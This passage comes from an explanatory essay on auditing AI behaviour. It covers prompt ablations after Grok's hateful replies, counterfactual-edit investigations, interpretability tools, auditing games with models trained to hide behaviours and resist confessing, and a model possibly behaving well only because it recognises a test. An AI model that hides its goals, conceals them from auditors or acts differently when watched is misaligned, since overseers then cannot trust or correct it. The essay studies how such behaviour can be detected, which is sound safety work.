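- 20% with all three lines
- 5% with any two
- 0% with one or none

Removing only A lowers the rate of harmful replies from 20% to 5%, a drop of 15 percentage points. Removing only B or only C has the same effect. The three drops add up to 45 points, although the original rate was only 20%. An auditor could truthfully report that deleting A would have prevented three quarters of the harmful replies, and a colleague could truthfully report the same about B.

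The total is too high because it counts joint effects more than once. Each pair of lines produces 5 points that neither line produces alone, which makes 15 points for the three pairs. Having all three together adds the remaining 5. Removing A eliminates two of the pair effects and the three-way effect, or 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points. Over the three removals, the auditor counts each pair effect twice and the three-way effect three times:

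2 × 15 + 3 × 5 = 45

(With redundant passages, removing one at a time had the opposite problem and gave scores of zero. Shapley values would give each line a third of the 20 points here.)

The removals also leave out half of the possible combinations. Here are the rates from the example next to another set that an auditor might find:

| Lines present | Rate in the example | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
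| None | 0% | 5% |
| A only, B only or C only | 0% | 5% |
| Any two | 5% | 5% |
| All three | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who tests the full set and then removes each line in turn sees only the last two rows, so the two cases look the same. In the first case, deleting any two lines solves the problem. In the second, one reply in 20 would still be harmful with all three deleted, and the auditor would have to look for a cause in the posts, the remaining instructions or the model. Testing each line alone also misses the pairs. Three lines have 2³ = 8 combinations, and without further assumptions the auditor cannot work out the rate for one from the other seven. Estimating the rate for each combination also takes many replies.

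xAI had more than three lines to consider. The update added 11, including one that described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically oneself, and 11 lines have 2,048 combinations. The company could have kept the other eight lines in place and tested the eight combinations of the main suspects. That would be reasonable, but the results would hold only with the other lines present. The published line about politically incorrect claims may also have been active at the same time. Since it closely resembles the added line about offending people, one might have strengthened the other or made it redundant.

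### What xAI disclosed, and whether anyone has reproduced it

xAI published the text of the added instructions, the times of the update and shutdown, and a description of what the three lines did. It did not give the rate of harmful replies with or without any line, the number of runs, the combinations it tried or the threads it used. Nor did it mention testing other models.

xAI said that after deleting the added instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had set off the harmful replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. This shows that the repaired system handled those threads, but not which repair was responsible. xAI had also "refactored the entire system", and The Decoder reports that the company had temporarily withdrawn the prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* documents another change, a line added on July 12: "You never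 parrot the crap from context."

The same words can also have a different cause. A few days later, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, sometimes searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme (Willison, 2025). By then xAI had deleted the added instructions.

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning the July 8 instructions, on Grok or on other models. Outsiders could have tested the 11 added lines on Grok 3 through the API for about ten months, but requests for that model now go to Grok 4.3, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*.

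Grok 4.3 is not a good substitute for the version of Grok running in July 2025. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model was more likely to answer users who presented themselves as conservative, and the content of its answers had changed considerably. The researcher could compare the two models only because they had saved the earlier conversations.

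A proper rerun would require Grok 3's parameters. In August 2025, Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that xAI had promised to release the model within six months. *Grok 3 (retired)* (2026), an entry in an online model directory, still listed it as proprietary on September 8, 2026. Researchers would also need the rest of the system prompt and the posts that Grok received, some of which users or X may since have deleted. If they had the parameters but not the full prompt or the original posts, they could still use newly written threads to test whether the added lines produce hate speech in Grok 3 more often than in other models.

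## Testing explanations by editing the prompt and running the model again

xAI did not publish the rates of harmful replies in its ablations. An automated system called CHIVE runs similar experiments on other models and records a rate for every edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used it to find and explain thousands of unexpected behaviours.

### From a strange answer to an explanation

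CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) works in four steps:

1. It gives a language model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. It writes a yes/no question about the behaviour, and another model answers that question for each response to get a rate.
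3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the rate again. It tries 5 to 15 edits per behaviour.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The judge runs separately from the investigator but is the same model, so the two may share blind spots. A full investigation costs about $2.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing this function:

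randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that the result would be 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, and the investigator tried these edits to find out why:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
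|---|---|
| Original, with the names "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Names changed to "a" and "min" | 17% |
| Names changed to "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the two numbers do | 73% |
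| Request added to find bugs | 43% |

CHIVE concluded that "max" and "min" together lead Gemma to treat the result as lying between them. Changing one name cuts the original 87% error rate by 70 points, and changing the other cuts it by 80. These drops add up to far more than 87 points because most of the error occurs only when both names are present.

### Edits on which explanations disagree

Nobody knows the true causes of most of these behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do on related inputs, a standard called *counterfactual simulatability*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly. If it doesn't, the explanation misled the reader about the model's behaviour. In the paper's tests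 of language models, plausible explanations were no better than the rest at helping readers predict what the model would do.

The standard can rank explanations that fit the original output equally well. In another CHIVE investigation, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit. The show was also first in the list, so fame and position both fit all 30 responses.

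If the model picked the show because it was famous, it should still pick it when the show moves to the end of the list, but if it picked the show because of its position, it should mostly stop. After the move, the model picked the show in only 4 of 30 responses, which is about the one in seven we would expect if it picked two of the 14 shows at random.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong this evidence is. Suppose the fame explanation predicts that the model will still pick the show 90% of the time, and the position explanation predicts 15%. The result then favours position by

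(0.15⁴ × 0.85²⁶) / (0.9⁴ × 0.1²⁶) ≈ 10²¹ to 1

In the earlier example with two candidate prompts, the text favoured one over the other by only 9 to 8, so the ranking depended on the prior. Here almost any prior would give the same ranking. However, the calculation works only if each explanation makes a definite prediction. Someone could defend the fame explanation by adding that fame matters only near the top of a list, so it is best to write predictions down before running the edited prompt.

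Ruling out a candidate cause can take more than one edit. In the coding case, the rest of the script might have caused the error. Gemma still made the error when given only the function, so the rest of the script was not necessary. But the script and the names could each have been enough to cause the error, which is called overdetermination. With the full script but neutral names, the error almost disappeared, so the rest of the script was not sufficient either.

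### What 30 responses can detect

A rate measured on 30 responses is imprecise. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of responses. For 26 out of 30, this is √(0.867 × 0.133/30), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, 12 points either way. For a rate near 50% it is 18 points.

The difference between two rates includes sampling error from both. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/30), or 13 points, so a difference has to reach about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The true difference has to be about 35 points to have an 80% probability of being detected. Detecting a 10-point difference as reliably would take about 390 responses to each version.

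In the coding case, the drop from 87% to 73% after adding a comment could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 43% after asking for bugs is unlikely to be.

Trying many edits also produces false alarms. If none of 15 edits had any effect, there would still be a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) that at least one passed a 5% significance test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore set much stricter limits for the claims they used to test predictions. Each claim was that an edit changes a behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. They counted it as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. They also repeated the edits and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up.

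These limits make the labels reliable, but CHIVE can miss causes with modest effects. A phrase that made a harmful reply 10 percentage points more likely would matter a lot in a product with millions of users, but 30 responses would probably not reveal it.

One way to detect smaller effects is to reuse an existing response instead of sampling new ones. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities the model gives to each next token in such a response under the original and edited prompts. The paper applies this method to moral dilemmas in which the user suggests that the dilemma's author is in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found explicit mentions of it in only 113 of 500 responses. Comparing probabilities can reveal an influence that the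 text doesn't mention, though it is less direct evidence of how often the final answer would change.

### Reading activations instead of running edits

An auditor might hope to skip these experiments by looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally, such as its hidden states:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
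- A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in words.
- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. None could edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would mean running the experiment or nearly running it.

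The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
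| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit with a second target model, with more tool calls, or after an AI agent had worked overnight to improve how the predictors used the tools.

The tools influenced the predictors, but the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of Twitch streamers and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

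The main problem seems to be that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. The NLA explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered. The causal link might be in the activations where current tools can't find it, or finding it might require the model's weights or circuits.

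*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect this from NLAs. Training rewards an NLA when a second model can rebuild the activation from the NLA's description, but a description can contain enough information for that and still be wrong about what the activation does. Im and colleagues found a similar gap in a different setting. They trained one small module to reproduce the activations that an edited prompt would cause, and another to reproduce the edit's effect on the next-token probabilities. In the DeepSeek model, the first module matched the activations better but recovered 20.4% of the effect on the probabilities, compared with 47.8% for the second.

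### Games with a known answer

Similar tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and challenge auditors to find it. The researchers know the right answer because they trained the behaviour into the model. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using an NLA found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

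*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers run many such games on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each model was trained to have its behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and was trained not to confess using one of two methods. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

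With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that use the model's internals helped on the easiest models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

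An SAE was useful for one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. But with each of three other tools, the investigator found it in 14 or 15 runs, and two of those tools didn't need access to the model's internals.

An investigator in AuditBench has to discover the behaviour, so a hint about the topic is useful, and the investigator can follow up by asking the model about regulation. A CHIVE predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge, without running any tests, whether a particular edit would change it.

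Implanted behaviours may also be easier to see. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. An auditor can therefore look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually something ordinary in the prompt, such as the name "max", so a tool that reports it adds nothing to what the auditor can already read there.

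How easily implanted behaviours can be detected also depends on how researchers implant them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time when a new model had learned it by imitating one of these models. A tool's success in an auditing game therefore depends partly on the training method, and nobody knows which method best represents behaviours that arise naturally.

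### When auditors might still need the tools

Anyone who can run the model can make CHIVE's edits, so nobody needs a tool to predict their results. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a stand-in for harder questions that edits can't easily answer. For example, a model may have avoided causing harm only because it recognised that it was being tested. To check this with prompts, an auditor would need a scenario that seemed real and still gave the model a chance to do serious harm. In a comment on a forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the experiment a fair test that lowered their opinion of the tools, but adds that it did not test the strongest case for them.

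Karvonen and colleagues tested another argument for the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each of four behaviours that Anthropic researchers had explained using NLAs, and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that an auditor will often have the right explanation on the list already and mainly needs help choosing it.

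The researchers still think the tools provide valuable evidence about internal states. They recommend treating causal explanations drawn from the tools as only suggestive, and testing them by editing the prompt or the activations where possible. They would also like reports to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation. I think any audit that relies on these tools should do at least this much.

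### Asking the model itself

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Each model received one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and answered yes or no. The smaller model was trained on about 37,000 examples and the larger on about 40,000.

They then tested the models on a kind of question that was not in the training data. The prompt contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, and the model was asked whether its answer would have changed without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes for 82% of the opinions that had changed its answer and for only 9% of those that had not. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, identifying only 11% of the opinions that had changed its answer, up from none.

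Both trained models did about as well on new claims from CHIVE as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But the smaller model does not seem to have used special knowledge of itself. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, and the same was true the other way round. So an auditor has no reason yet to trust a model's prediction about itself over another model's.

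Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often described specific effects that were wrong.

### What an edit can fail to isolate

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as ground truth. They expect many of CHIVE's written explanations, even convincing ones, to be incomplete or partly wrong.

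One explanation in the coding case is that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug in order to be helpful. CHIVE's report lists this as refuted because Gemma still made the error 43% of the time when asked to find bugs. But the request halved the error rate, so the explanation may be partly right. The request may instead have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, which would have nothing to do with avoiding criticism. Because the edit both invited criticism and encouraged checking, we can't tell from this result which change reduced the errors.

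Many edits change more than one thing. Moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list also put another show first. Changing "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" made the names both less meaningful and shorter. The error also mostly disappeared with the longer names "multiplier" and "offset", which suggests that shortening the names was not what fixed it. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of edits that a separate model flagged for changing more than one thing, but such a check can miss some differences.

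The way CHIVE counts a behaviour can also mislead. In the coding case, a response counted as free of the error if it gave the correct range or no range at all. An edit that made Gemma skip the range would therefore have appeared to fix the error. Someone would have to read the responses to rule that out.

Like xAI's ablations, CHIVE's edits leave the model unchanged. They show that the names trigger the error in Gemma, but not which part of Gemma's training made it respond to names this way, or whether other models would do the same.

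Rival explanations are hardest to separate when they predict the same result for every edit anyone has tried. Anthropic's researchers made test scenarios more realistic and found that NLA descriptions mentioned testing less often, as one would expect if the model recognised tests. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that tracked only how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need a prompt that looks artificial but that the model doesn't take for a test, or a test that looks entirely natural but that the model still recognises.

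## A small network with every explanation of its workings listed

When rival explanations predict the same result for every edit to a prompt, an auditor with access to the model could look for a difference inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a neural network runs and which of its parts run it. If only one algorithm fitted the network's internal activity, the auditor could use it to choose between the explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, and they rarely found only one algorithm that fitted.

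The networks learned logical functions such as *exclusive-or* (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 (OR) but not both (AND). Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. Both algorithms give the same outputs, but their intermediate steps differ, so we might expect to be able to tell from the neurons which one the network uses.

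### Two readings of the same neurons

Take a made-up network with inputs A and B and two hidden neurons:

n₁ = A + B

n₂ = max(0, 2(A + B) − 1)

output = 3n₁ − 2n₂

| A | B | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. To say what n₁ does, we have to decide which of its values count as "off". It computes OR if only 0 is off, and AND if both 0 and 1 are. The same is true of n₂. One explanation could therefore be that n₁ computes OR and n₂ computes AND, and another could be the reverse. In both explanations, the output is 1 when OR is on and AND is off.

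In both accounts, running the network and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the neurons first and then running the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues call a labelling with this property a *consistent mapping*.

A stricter test swaps values between runs. We run the network on one input and record a neuron's value, then run it on another input with the neuron fixed at that value. We make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of all input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

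Suppose we run the network on A = B = 0 but give n₁ the value 2, which it has when A = B = 1. The output is 6, which we count as 1 because it is above 0.5. If n₁ is OR, the algorithm has OR on and AND off, so it correctly predicts 1. If n₁ is AND, the algorithm has AND on and OR off, so it wrongly predicts 0. The OR account is right for all 16 pairs, and the AND account is right for 6. To tell the two accounts apart here, we had to intervene on the network as well as observe it.

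### Counting every explanation

It is harder to settle on one explanation for a real trained network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two directions.

One search started from the network's parts and looked for *circuits*, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that link the inputs to the output. A circuit's *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the whole network. The search found 85 circuits with an error of zero. Each had an average of about 536 consistent mappings to logic gates, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

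The other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps under swaps. The researchers tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 locations altogether. So even the stricter test did not show which algorithm the network used, or where.

The figure of 45,543 probably overstates the problem, because a consistent mapping can be wrong about what happens under a swap, as in the two-neuron example. Some of the explanations are also nearly the same. In another XOR network, four of 56 possible algorithms passed the swap test, in 12 locations. Two of the four, one combining OR with "not both" and the other combining AND with "neither", used the same neurons and differed only in which values counted as 0 and 1. Even without such duplicates, more than one location remained.

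The researchers then repeated the experiment on many networks:

| What changed | Explanations, starting from circuits | Explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grew from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training inputs included noise | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | Average stayed at about 10 |
| Network learned up to four functions at once | Fell | Fell |

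Noise roughly halved the number of perfect circuits, from 52 to 29, but each circuit had about seven times as many interpretations. Learning several functions lowered the counts, probably because the network had fewer neurons for each function. Beyond four functions, the counts no longer fell significantly. Under 2% of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one location for exactly one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

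A complete search is impossible in large networks, but a partial search can be enough to show that a network has more than one valid circuit. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers have any valid circuit, each of these can continue it, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

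### Circuits in language models

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually replace the signal on one connection, or *edge*, with the signal from an altered prompt. They measure how much the output changes, average this over many prompts, and keep the edges with the largest average effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts and settings.

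In GPT-2 Small, the effect of an edge varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. A popular fast approximation often gave a standard deviation larger than the average. The researchers then reran circuit discovery on varied sets of prompts, using three small models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. Two circuits of ten edges that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

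| Prompts used | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, randomly resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.80 | 15% |

Changing the settings could matter even more. In one Llama model, six versions of the method found circuits for comparing years that all had an error of about 20%. Yet their overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.09.

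This instability might come from using too few prompts, in which case more data would fix it, so it does not prove that several explanations are equally good. When an explanation is not identifiable, even unlimited data would leave several candidates. In the XOR networks, the researchers tried all four possible inputs and several candidates still remained. A circuit with an error of 44% also isn't a good explanation, so disagreement among such circuits is less surprising than disagreement among perfect ones.

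*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings. The average in these tests was well below 0.8.

### Certifying the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose leaving out the unstable parts of a circuit. Suppose we have a set of crocodile photographs and want to find the circuit an image model uses to recognise crocodiles. Their method draws 1,000 random subsets of the photographs, dropping each photograph with a probability of 60%, and runs circuit discovery on each subset. A neuron or edge goes into the certified circuit only if more than 95% of the runs include it.

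The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If someone replaces one photograph, the new one is in only 40% of the subsets, so it can affect at most 40% of the runs. A neuron that more than 95% of runs included is still in more than 55%, a majority. Two replacements could affect 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the runs, which is too many. In general, the certificate covers r changes if

1 − pʳ ≤ τ − 0.5

where p is the probability of dropping a photograph and τ is the required share of runs. Covering five changes with the same τ would mean dropping about 89% of the photographs each time, so strong guarantees need large datasets.

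In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many neurons.

The image results are less impressive than they look, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on this test. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the photographs. The circuits may be good at recognising the class, but they cannot explain why the model failed.

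The certificate also covers only changes to the examples. Another discovery method could produce a different circuit with its own certificate, so stability under one kind of change doesn't make an explanation identifiable.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

It may not matter which circuit an analyst finds if all the circuits do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct answer was D. The researchers kept this task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each model, 75 in all.

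The circuits looked different from one another. Even two from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others, so the edges that seemed specific to one band were 97% as useful on the other bands. In the other models, they were 81% to 96% as useful.

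They also ran a swap test on the full models, moving the internal state from a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the moved state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case where one existed. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, a separate ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

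However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but those from the common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

### What an auditor would receive

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) considers what happens when a company files a circuit as evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system. Such a filing is of little use if another competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have filed something incompatible.

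Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Paul had lunch, and Paul passed the salt to" with "Anna". The study varied seven choices, including how to switch edges off, how to score a circuit and how large it may be. Every option came from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely it was spread.

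Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came mainly from a widely distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in late layers. Mahale proposes that a claim should count as fit to file only if a large enough share of defensible analyses agree on it, and even the lowest threshold in the study was 80%.

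Standardising the analysis reduced the disagreement, but not enough. Agreeing on how to score circuits, the most influential choice, lowered it to 59%. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement was still 27%.

Mahale then checked whether the circuits at least succeeded and failed on the same examples. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

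κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, barely more than the roughly 59.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.015). Mahale therefore rejects the idea that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Makou and colleagues used one main method and varied the words, while Mahale used one task and varied the method. The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit Makou and colleagues found kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was about 51%, which is close to chance if the test is a choice between two names. Careful analysts would reject a circuit that cannot do the task,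 so the 73% probably overstates how often they would disagree.

Quality does not explain everything, though. Mahale found that κ stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes with an accuracy of 95%.

Makou and colleagues did not report κ, but their circuits may also fail on different examples. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, so pairs would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples if their errors were unrelated.

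The Pythia models probably handle rare and common words with one mechanism, and each circuit is probably an imperfect copy of it with its own errors. The swap test is good evidence for a single mechanism because it used the full models rather than any circuit. Calculating κ for the Pythia circuits and running transfer tests on Mahale's more accurate ones would help check whether the circuits are imperfect copies. Mahale's evidence comes from one small model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model had not yet been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

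Both papers give an auditor reason not to present a single circuit as the explanation. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. In their four larger models, the edges common to all five conditions fell short on accuracy, and using the edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of that gap. A consensus makes more sense here than for the equally accurate lending models in a Rashomon set, because all the circuits describe the same network.

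### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their XOR results. One is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They cite a dispute over a method that searches for algorithms inside networks. Critics warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. The method's defenders answered that the explanations still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but predict the same motion.

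This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to stop a harmful output and can do so with either explanation, but a weaker one for an auditor who has to say why the output occurred. Two explanations can also agree on every test so far and disagree on the next, as the two accounts of n₁ and n₂ did when we swapped a value.

Another reply is to add stricter criteria. The simplest, a form of regularization, is to prefer the smallest circuit. This preference did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and to show that the parts left out have no effect. If two circuits were each sufficient, an explanation might then have to include both, like the pair of passages {A, B} in the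 false-answer example.

Researchers could also combine criteria. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience in which researchers seek explanations at several levels and try to refute them in several ways. Two criteria were enough for the two-neuron network, where both accounts were consistent but only one survived the swaps. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would rule out all but one explanation for larger networks.

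### Testing against a random network

Some explanations can fail a much easier test. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers make similar mistakes. In one demonstration, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a review was positive.

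Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose treating interpretability as statistical inference, in which an explanation is an estimate that has a margin of error and must do better than stated alternatives. The most basic alternative is the *null hypothesis* that the finding would also appear in a network with random parameters. Suppose a method gives its explanation of a trained model a score of 0.8. An auditor could apply the method to 99 random networks of the same design. If none of them scored 0.8 or more, the p-value would be 1/100. If 30 did, it would be 31/100, and the score would be no evidence that the method had found anything the model learned. For classifiers trained on activations, they report that such a test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

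Mahale's circuits do better than random ones on a related test. Among circuits of equal size, the filed statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for randomly chosen edges. The circuits contain some information, even if not enough for a reliable filing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a very low bar. Two incompatible explanations could both clear it.

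## A financial assistant that causes harm: assigning blame when the cause is uncertain

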